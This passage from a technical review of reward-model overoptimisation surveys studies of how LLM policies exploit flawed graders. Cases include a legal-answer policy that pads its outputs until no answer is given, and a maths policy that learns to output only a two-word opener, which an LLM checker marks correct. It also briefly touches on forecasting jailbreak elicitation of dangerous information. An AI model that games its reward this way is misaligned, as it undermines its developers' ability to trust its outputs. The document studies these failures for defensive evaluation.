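These results probably show ensembles at their best. Random starting values and data order give each model different errors, which averaging the scores or scoring conservatively when the models disagree can remove. But all five models started from the same pretrained model and saw the same labels. If the labels favour long answers, all five are likely to learn to favour them, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

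The synthetic design also hides any mistakes that the five models copy from the reference. Aouad and colleagues cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) with a more guarded conclusion in its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### A hand-written reward for legal answers

Overoptimisation doesn't require a learned grader. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, using a hand-written reward formula. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3), each standardised against outputs from the untrained model. It didn't depend on whether the answer was right.

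They measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three points early in training.

| Training step (of 476) | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The drop is 14 fewer correct answers out of 84, in one training run with randomly sampled outputs, so its size is uncertain. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal with little KL divergence.

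By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50% to 7%, mostly because of missing answers. The prompt specified "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" on the last line, and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. Outputs had grown to the 256-token limit, so the answer line may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency not to answer. In either case, the formula rewarded the change. Outputs in the second half of training scored about 1.0 on average, while a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1.

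The results don't show that the model became worse at legal reasoning. When it answered, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but this is based on only about 35 answers. On the smaller set of 84 questions, it gave five readable answers and got one right. The accuracy figures for steps 15 to 45 don't separate wrong answers from missing ones.

A measure of true quality can fail to reveal a failure this large. During training, Sahoo and Shenk also logged a score that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. A model that guesses at random and a model that never answers both average 0 on this scale. On the 320 questions, this score would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.03 while accuracy collapsed.

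## Reward-model benchmarks: whether a higher score predicts a better-trained model

Measuring true quality at every stage of optimisation is expensive, so developers usually choose between reward models with a benchmark, a fixed set of answers whose relative quality they already know. They score the answers with each reward model and compute its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons it gets right.

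Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a benchmark contains three pairs of answers to the same maths question, and two reward models, A and B, score them as follows.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Scores from A | Scores from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with working | Correct, without working | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 1.0 |
| Correct, with a slip in the working | Long, confident and wrong | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 3.0 |
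| Wrong by a factor of ten | Gibberish | −1.5 and −1.0 | −1.0 and −1.5 |

Both models rank two of the three pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 67%. A wrongly scores gibberish above a near miss, but both scores are so low that best-of-N would return neither answer if any of the others were available. B gives its highest score to the long wrong answer, so best-of-N would pick that answer from the six, and reinforcement learning would train the policy to write more like it.

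### Accuracy and results in 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the reference that defines true quality, with the other nine as imperfect graders. The policy and all ten reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open LLM. They optimised the policy with best-of-N and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm).

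For each of the 90 combinations, they divided the gain in true quality by the gain from optimising against the reference itself. The Spearman correlation between this ratio and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

Wen and colleagues call this a weak positive correlation, which seems to understate it for best-of-N. But reward models with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent results.

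Some loss comes from noise alone, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If true quality and the noise are both Gaussian, and a is the ranking accuracy on random pairs, the share of any gain in score that reflects true quality is cos²(πa), with the angle in radians. Wen and colleagues solved an equivalent equation numerically. The share is about 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75%, and 90% at 90%. In this model, a developer would need to know only the accuracy.

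The experiments did not fit the model well. With one reward model as the reference, true quality hardly fell as best-of-N drew more candidates. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every grader, although the accuracies were similar. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether overoptimisation will occur.

Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones best predicted best-of-N results, while accuracy at telling top answers from middling ones best predicted PPO results. They attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy towards higher-ranked answers. This suggests that a benchmark for reinforcement learning should concentrate on comparisons among good answers.

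Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* also recommends several comparisons per prompt, with answers from various models. It warns that a benchmark designed to track overoptimisation very closely can become worse at predicting some results developers care about.

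### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. This makes these prompts less likely to appear in the tests developers use on the trained policy.

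In five of the areas, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones. The reward model gets credit only if it scores the good answer above all three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

The sixth area also tests the size of the scores. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers, and a reward model that strongly prefers one would push a policy to give only that one. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread among the right answers.

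Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The tests covered maths, coding, factual questions and following instructions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

This is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for mild selection among one policy's ordinary answers. But the researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones gave so many right answers that the choice of reward model made little difference. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A result for 16 candidates is also weak evidence about searches over thousands.

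The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The policy averaged 54.1 before training. The best-of-16 column below covers different tasks, so its figures can't be compared with those in the last column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | After PPO |
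|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from that lineage, trained to be bad | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from that lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the three bad reward models, which the researchers had trained on reversed preferences as a control, but it did not help choose among the nine good ones from the policy's lineage. Those nine spanned nearly 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other. The correlation between benchmark score and policy result, calculated from the nine published pairs of figures, is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. For the same nine, the correlation between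 benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.71, but it falls to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model.

The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while the one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72.

The nine reward models may have given similar results partly because of how the researchers chose the final policies. They tried various training settings and reported the best checkpoint from each search, so a policy that improved and then got worse would be reported at its peak. A developer who can't measure true quality during training can't tell when a policy has peaked, and might see larger differences between reward models.

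### The match between reward model and policy

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing LLM further on preferences. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores started from a different LLM than the policy did, though the two LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues found that the gap remained under a weaker KL penalty and that the same pattern appeared with other benchmarks. Switching benchmarks would not have helped, since scores on RewardBench 2 and four other measures correlated at 0.89 or higher across their 17 reward models.

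Malik and colleagues did not establish why the match matters. Of the 17 reward models, the three based on Llama were the best at picking from 16 answers the policy wrote before training, so the problem must have arisen during training, either from new kinds of answer or from the way PPO used the scores.

Reward models may favour answers from related models. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from models in the same family, slightly higher than other reward models did. A policy trained against an unrelated reward model might therefore learn to imitate the style of the reward model's family without answering any better. The test didn't measure whether this happens.

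The spread of the scores could also be responsible. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Razin and colleagues showing that training slows when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. For example, a reward model that scored all of a policy's answers between 0.50 and 0.51 could rank them perfectly and still barely push the policy towards the better ones. Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which depends on which policy wrote the answers.

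Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Their evidence comes from one policy and one mismatched base model, so the penalty for a mismatch may differ in size elsewhere. Gehrmann objects to shared benchmarks more generally, because a reward model encodes one organisation's policies, such as which requests to refuse, and so may not be comparable with another organisation's.

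### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues studied which errors in a reward model actually affect training. They analysed policy gradient, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite list of possible outputs and scores between −1 and 1. The policy gives each output a number called a logit, and the output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If no two outputs share any features, the logit of output y changes at the rate

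π(y) · (s(y) − s̄),

where π(y) is the current probability of y, s(y) is its score, and s̄ is the policy's average score. Training therefore raises outputs that score above average and lowers those that score below, and it has more effect on outputs that the policy already writes often.

A reward model's error is harmful if a bad output scores higher than the best one, because the policy may then learn to produce the bad output. A bad output that scores only moderately well can also do harm if the policy writes it often, because its probability grows first and the policy can keep producing it for a long time before moving on to something better.

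Errors below the average score usually do little harm. If the average is 0, it makes little difference whether a bad output scores −0.2 or −0.9, since training makes it rarer in both cases. In the opening example, A makes an error of this kind when it scores gibberish above a near miss. An excellent output that scores below average is the exception, because training then suppresses an output the policy should learn to produce.

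Some scoring errors are beneficial because they keep the policy away from mediocre outputs. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output had a true quality of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. When the scores were perfectly accurate and the mediocre output started out more likely than the best one, the policy moved almost all its probability to the mediocre output and stalled there. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They prove that, without this error, the stall can be arbitrarily long if the best output is unlikely enough at the start.

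They found a similar effect in a real LLM, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at first, giving half the reward for following it alone sometimes led the model to learn only that one, while rewarding the model only when it followed both let it learn both. The opposite happened for some pairs of instructions, so partial credit isn't always a mistake.

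### Rare errors and the length of training

The policy's own probabilities appear to offer some protection against rare defects. Shang and colleagues consider a reward model that is correct except on a set of outputs with total starting probability p. They prove that training against it for a time T gives almost the same policy as training against true quality, as long as p is small enough. To keep the two policies' probabilities for any set of outputs within ε of each other, it suffices that

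p ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error in the scores and B is the largest length of any output's feature vector. This goes beyond the obvious point that a policy rarely samples rare outputs, because it holds even if each training step takes every possible output into account.

But the condition gets stricter quickly as training continues. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the initial probability of faulty outputs must be below about one in a million for T = 1, and below about one in 24 billion for T = 2. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a policy may stay safe for much longer than it guarantees.

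When there are only two outputs, a bad output with the higher score eventually becomes the more likely one, but this takes much longer if it starts out rare. Suppose the bad output scores 1, the good one scores 0, and they share no features. Measuring time as the number of training steps times the step size, the formula for the logits gives the time the bad output takes to reach a probability of 50% as about 6.6 if it starts at 10%, 506 if it starts at 0.1%, and 500,000 if it starts at one in a million.

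For small p, the time is roughly 1/(2p), so an error's rarity delays it but does not prevent it. The change is also sudden. An output that starts at 0.1% has reached only 1% after 452 of the 506 units of time. A developer who tested the policy at that point would find few bad answers and might conclude that more training was safe.

Two conditions limit how much the theorem can reassure a developer. First, p is the total probability of all the outputs that the reward model gets wrong. Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, but if the reward model overrates every answer that contains flattery, such errors may be quite common. Second, the theorem assumes that scores are limited. The catastrophic Goodhart result of Kwa and colleagues depends on scores with no upper limit, where Δ could be enormous.

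Third, real outputs share features, so training that makes one output more likely also makes similar outputs more likely. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long answers and greatly overrates extremely long ones. The policy may never write an extremely long answer at the start, but as it learns to write slightly longer answers, extremely long ones become more likely. The theorem allows for shared features, but only within its strict limit on p. It therefore gives much more reassurance about isolated, very rare errors in short training runs than about errors that are extreme cases of a common tendency.

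### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their categories to design harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse answer in the comparison scores below the reward model's average for the policy's own answers. In the opening example, suppose the six answers are typical of the policy. A's average is then about 0.4 and the gibberish scores −1.0, so A's accuracy rises from 67% to 100%. B's average is about 0.8 and the long wrong answer scores 3.0, so B's accuracy stays at 67%.

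Because the measure depends on the policy, a developer has to sample some of the policy's answers, which takes little compute compared with training. The measure can also mislead, because a reward model that scored every benchmark answer below the policy's average would get 100% even if it ranked them all wrongly.

The researchers trained four small policies (1 to 3 billion parameters) against each of 13 reward models, running every combination three times. They used a separate reward model to measure true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Shang and colleagues infer that errors on improbable answers were not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicted improvement so poorly.

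These correlations are weaker than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. Their reward models all shared a base model with the policy and differed only in how many of their labels were wrong, which may have made the results easier to predict.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Shang and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on their training prompts, using the same separate reward model to rank the answers and to measure the improvement. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results less well as they rewrote more of the benchmark's prompts. A developer can avoid part of the problem by labelling comparisons on the prompts the policy will train on, but even then the prediction is weak.

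### Worst-category scores

Average accuracy can hide a weakness in one area. A reward model with accuracies of 80%, 80% and 50% on three kinds of prompt has the same average as one with 70% on all three, but a policy might learn to exploit the area where the first model is no better than chance. This suggests judging a reward model by its accuracy in its worst area.

The evidence for doing so comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Part of the benchmark consists of 16,038 human votes, each choosing between two chatbot answers. The rest has 32 answers to each of 2,555 questions whose answers a program can check.

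The same grader can score very differently on the two parts. On the harder prompts in the human part, the baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, evidently a length-based rule, matched 59.8% of votes, slightly more than the 59.3% matched by a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On the checkable questions, the baseline picked the correct answer only 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

To see which scores predicted training results, the researchers used each of nine selected reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. People then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models, without knowing which was which. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse training results.

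The researchers report the finding about worst cases in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their post about the benchmark. They divided the human votes into six categories, such as coding and maths, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. They then summarised each reward model's six category scores by taking a high, middle or low point among them. For nearly every measure, lower points correlated better with the results of training. For accuracy, the correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the point was near the bottom of the range.

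Frick and colleagues say only that the lower scores "may correlate more", and their caution seems right. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. The 0.80 is also the highest of many correlations they calculated from the same nine results, so it probably overstates the true value.

They suggest that the policy exploits any area where the reward model is weak, but their experiment gave it little opportunity to do that. For each prompt, the original LLM wrote 16 answers and each reward model picked the ones it preferred. The policy then learned from these fixed choices. It never generated new answers for the reward model to score, so it could not search for mistakes that scored highly. A reward model that was weak in one category may instead have just supplied bad training examples there.

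Even the worst category's score is an average over hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so it can hide a few bad answers that the reward model rated very highly.

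## Auditing the highest-scored outputs of 13 reward models

A developer can look for such answers directly by having the policy write many answers to each prompt and checking whether the highest-scored ones are good. Gui and colleagues turned this check into an audit that ends with a recommended limit on N for best-of-N sampling.

### The procedure

For each prompt, the policy writes K answers. The developer scores each answer and labels it right or wrong. The main metric is the tail excess, which is the share of right answers in the top-scoring eighth minus the share among all K, averaged over prompts. With K = 32, the top eighth is four answers. If the tail excess is negative, an answer picked at random from the whole pool is more likely to be right than one picked from the top eighth.

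The developer calculates the tail excess on half of the prompts. If it is negative, the developer calculates how often best-of-N would return a right answer for eight values of N between 1 and 32, and limits N to the best of these values. Otherwise N stays at 32. The developer then tests whether the limit helps on the other half of the prompts, and repeats the process with the halves swapped.

Suppose two reward models, C and D, score the same eight answers to one prompt, and four of the answers are correct. They rank the answers as follows, from lowest score to highest.

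| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| **D** | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

Both models score the right answer higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so both have a ranking accuracy of 75%. But the top eighth is a single answer, which is wrong for C and right for D, so C's tail excess is −50 percentage points and D's is +50. The next table gives the chance that best-of-N returns a right answer when the N candidates are drawn at random from the eight.

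| N | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 61% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 93% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

C and D do equally well at N = 2, because a choice between two random answers depends only on ranking accuracy. With more candidates, accuracy among the highest-scored answers matters more. The audit would limit C to two candidates and set no limit for D.

### Six failures, all in code

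Gui and colleagues ran the audit on the checkable questions in Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The questions cover five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and writing short Python programs (the MBPP+ test set). Each task has about 510 questions, with 32 answers per question. Four LLMs wrote the answers. Gui and colleagues used the scores of 13 reward models with 1.8 to 340 billion parameters, which gave 65 combinations of model and task.

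The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on the Python task. The last column shows how much accuracy best-of-32 lost compared with the best N.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Loss at N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
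| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

The best N is 1 for four of the models, so a developer would do better not to use them on this task. On the held-out halves, the limits recovered almost exactly these losses. After correction for the number of tests, the gains were statistically significant for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, but not for the other two.

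The highest-scored wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function, and 13 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code. These are only correlations, and Gui and colleagues don't claim that the reward models were responding to these features.

The results also depended on which LLM had written the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign from one LLM to another. A limit on N that suits one policy may therefore be wrong for the next, so a developer who updates the policy has to repeat the audit.

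To check that the audit can detect a bad grader, Gui and colleagues also ran it on the benchmark's length-based baseline, which had a negative tail excess on all five tasks.

Across all 65 combinations, the limits raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of only 0.85 points, because most combinations needed no limit. Picking randomly among all 32 answers, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, did about as well. The strength of that preference was tuned on half of the data, and the method gained 0.68 points overall. On the six failing combinations, both methods gained about 9.2 points.

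### Ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well

The audit would be most useful if it found failures that ordinary validation misses. To test whether it did, Gui and colleagues compared how well different measures predicted where a limit would help. They ran 130 tests, two for each combination, and in nine of them the limit chosen on one half gave a statistically clear gain on the other.

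The tail excess predicted these nine cases with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ranking accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data don't show that the tail excess is the better predictor. Pairing each of the nine cases with each of the other 121 gives 1,089 pairs. The tail excess put about 18 of them in the wrong order, and ranking accuracy about 30.

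Ordinary validation would have been enough to reject the six failing models without a special audit, if it had measured ranking accuracy on Python programs. Four of the models ranked right programs above wrong ones less than half of the time, and the other two did so only slightly more than half of the time. Accuracy has to be measured on the task in question, though, because an average over all five tasks could have hidden the problem.

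Developers can use the tail excess, but not ranking accuracy, to identify which values of N are at risk. The toy models C and D have the same ranking accuracy, but only C needs a limit on N. Gui and colleagues also mention that rescaling the scores doesn't change the tail excess, but it doesn't change ranking accuracy either.

Both measures need labels. Gui and colleagues also tried a measure based only on the spread of the top scores, but its AUROC was 0.355, worse than guessing. Unusually high scores may belong to unusually good answers, and you can't tell from the scores alone.

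It is also unclear whether ranking accuracy would remain as informative in larger searches. The top four of 32 answers are the top 12.5%, and a defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores would rarely show up in either measure. Gui and colleagues saw a grader with high ranking accuracy fail only in simulation.

### A failure that depended on the input format

In a second experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and format showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy as N grew.

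When the Tulu 3 8B reward model saw only the answers on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). When it also saw the question, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and then fell by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

The clear fall disappeared when Gui and colleagues replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" in the usual chat format, and also when they paired each answer with the question from a different problem. In the version that produced the fall, the answer stood where the user's message normally goes, so much of the fall may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing question. A developer should therefore validate a reward model with the exact template it will have in use.

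Ranking accuracy was a less reliable guide here than the tail excess. Tulu's ranking accuracy was 58.1% in the case that failed, but only 56.9% on the GSM8K answers without questions, where accuracy hardly fell. This is only one comparison, so the evidence is weak.

### Why the winner needs a fresh score

The audit tests its limit on prompts that played no part in choosing it, so luck in the choice doesn't inflate the result.

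Luck can also inflate the winner's score within a single best-of-N run if the grader is noisy. An LLM judge, for example, might give the same answer 6 points one time and 8 the next. If two answers are equally good and the judge's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the higher score is too high by 0.56σ on average. With 64 equally good answers, the highest score is too high by about 2.3σ on average, so sampling more candidates appears to produce a better answer when it doesn't.

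*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) removes this bias by never using the same score both to select an answer and to evaluate it. Suppose a judge scores two answers in three rounds. Answer E gets 8, 6 and 4, and answer F gets 5, 6 and 6. E has the higher average, so a naive evaluation gives the winner a value of 6.0. The holdout method picks a winner using two of the rounds, records that winner's score in the remaining round, and repeats this until each round has been left out once.

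| Rounds used to select | Average for E | Average for F | Winner | Winner's score in the other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7.0 | 5.5 | E | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | F | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | 6.0 | 5.5 | E | 6 |

The estimate is the average of the last column, 5.0. This is lower than the average score of either answer, so the method can be wrong in a single case. The method is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions. With more than N candidates, the full method also averages over every possible set of N.

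The estimate applies to a selector that uses two scores per answer, not three. Shah and Li prove that, with K scores per answer, no formula that uses only those scores can be unbiased for every kind of noise unless the selector it evaluates uses fewer than K.

Removing the bias also makes the estimate noisier. When all but one of the K scores go into selection and the noise is Gaussian, the worst-case mean squared error of the best unbiased method shrinks in proportion to σ²/√K. The error of the best method that allows some bias shrinks in proportion to σ²/K. For two equally good answers with 100 scores each, the holdout estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.032σ², compared with 0.010σ² for taking the higher average. The biased estimate was more accurate in seven of nine simulated settings with 16 scores per answer.

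A developer who can still query the judge can more simply select the winner as usual and then score it once more. For best-of-64 with one score per answer, this takes 65 judge calls instead of 64. The extra score is unbiased, and averaging over many prompts reduces its noise.

All of this assumes that the judge's errors are independent between calls. Shah and Li tested their method only on simulated scores. When repeated scores of the same answer had a correlation of 0.4, the method overestimated the winner's value by 0.14, on a scale where true values ran from 0 to 1. A real judge that overrates an answer for a bad reason will probably overrate it again for the same reason. In the extreme case, a reward model always gives an answer the same score, so scoring the winner again adds no information.

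Even with independent errors, the holdout method estimates only the average score the judge would give. If the judge always overrates long answers, fresh scores will overrate them too. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by using a program to check and label the answers, so the labels don't depend on the reward model's scores.

### Forecasting beyond the pool

Gui and colleagues' proof about pool size implies that the audit can't show how a reward model performs at values of N larger than the audit's pool. To check best-of-1,000, a developer would need at least 1,000 labelled answers per prompt, which is seldom affordable unless a program can do the labelling.

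Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, are more optimistic about a related problem. They forecast how a chatbot will respond to the most dangerous of, say, 100,000 queries after testing it on only 1,000. They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the chatbot's reply shows a particular bad behaviour. These estimates are useful even if no bad reply appears in the test, because they distinguish a query with p = 1 in 10,000 from one with p = 1 in a million.

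They convert each probability to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) predicts that the highest scores will roughly follow a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. If one test query in 100 has p above 1 in a million and one in 1,000 has p above 1 in 10,000, that factor is two-thirds. The forecast p for the worst query is then about 0.2% in 10,000 queries, 1.7% in 100,000 and 6.5% in a million.

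They tested this on queries that an LLM had written to extract dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the errors were cautious, meaning the forecast was too high, but 34% of forecasts were too low.

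The line is useful only if queries beyond the test continue the trend within it. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate this into two assumptions. The first is that the tail stays straight as far as the forecast extends. If the scores have a heavier tail than the line implies, the forecast will be too low. The second is that the test contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If one query in 100,000 uses a trick that no test query used, the line describes only the queries without the trick.

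Gui and colleagues make neither assumption. Their proof considers every possible quality curve, including one that changes abruptly just beyond the pool, so it can't rule out a later failure. Jones and colleagues can make a forecast because they exclude such abrupt changes. The test data alone can't settle which approach is right, because the two disagree about cases outside the data. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting how quickly high scores become rarer among wrong answers, to learn what kind of tail a grader's errors have. But using that plot to choose a larger N would also require assuming that the trend continues.

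The assumptions can fail on real data even when the extrapolation is short. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic prompts from real chatbot users and forecast the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They propose training the model itself to make its failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password game and a simulated maze with traps.

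Jones and colleagues forecast how high the top scores will be, in a setting where a high score is itself the danger. Forecasting a reward model's failures would also require predicting whether the answers with the top scores are good. To do that, the developer would have to assume that the relation between score and quality continues beyond the labelled answers, an assumption that fails in extremal Goodhart.

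Both methods also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, so neither covers reinforcement learning or an adaptive attacker. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that jailbreaks can make failures far more common in use than in training. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies, and left distribution shift to future work.

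As an alternative, they discuss searching for failures with an optimiser, which doesn't require assumptions about the shape of the tail. But a search can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, such as the one-in-10^582 string Kwa and colleagues found, and it can miss common ones if it doesn't cover the outputs where they occur.

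## Answer checkers in reinforcement learning: high marks for empty answers

Reinforcement learning also searches for outputs that a grader scores highly, and it can find grader failures that nobody thought to test for. One such grader is the answer checker, which developers use to train LLMs on questions with known answers. The checker compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if not.

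An ordinary program can check answers, but it will reject many right ones that come in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on maths answers. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they rejected about 14% of the right answers. When an LLM rechecked the rejected answers during training, the policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

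### Agreement on ordinary answers

Researchers usually validate an LLM checker by comparing its verdicts with those of another LLM. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, made a similar comparison on 2,500 questions from five test sets, with answers written by a smaller Qwen model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a kappa of 0.89 with GPT-4o. Five of the researchers also judged the answers to 500 of the questions. Kappa with their majority verdict was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 0.90 for GPT-4o. By this measure, either model would make a good checker.

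### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues had already used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the checker when training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply despite a small KL penalty.

The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases it wrote the same two-word phrase, which normally introduces a solution, and then stopped. Nearly all of its other answers were similar opening lines. The checker marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct. This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, since the policy earned high rewards without answering the questions.

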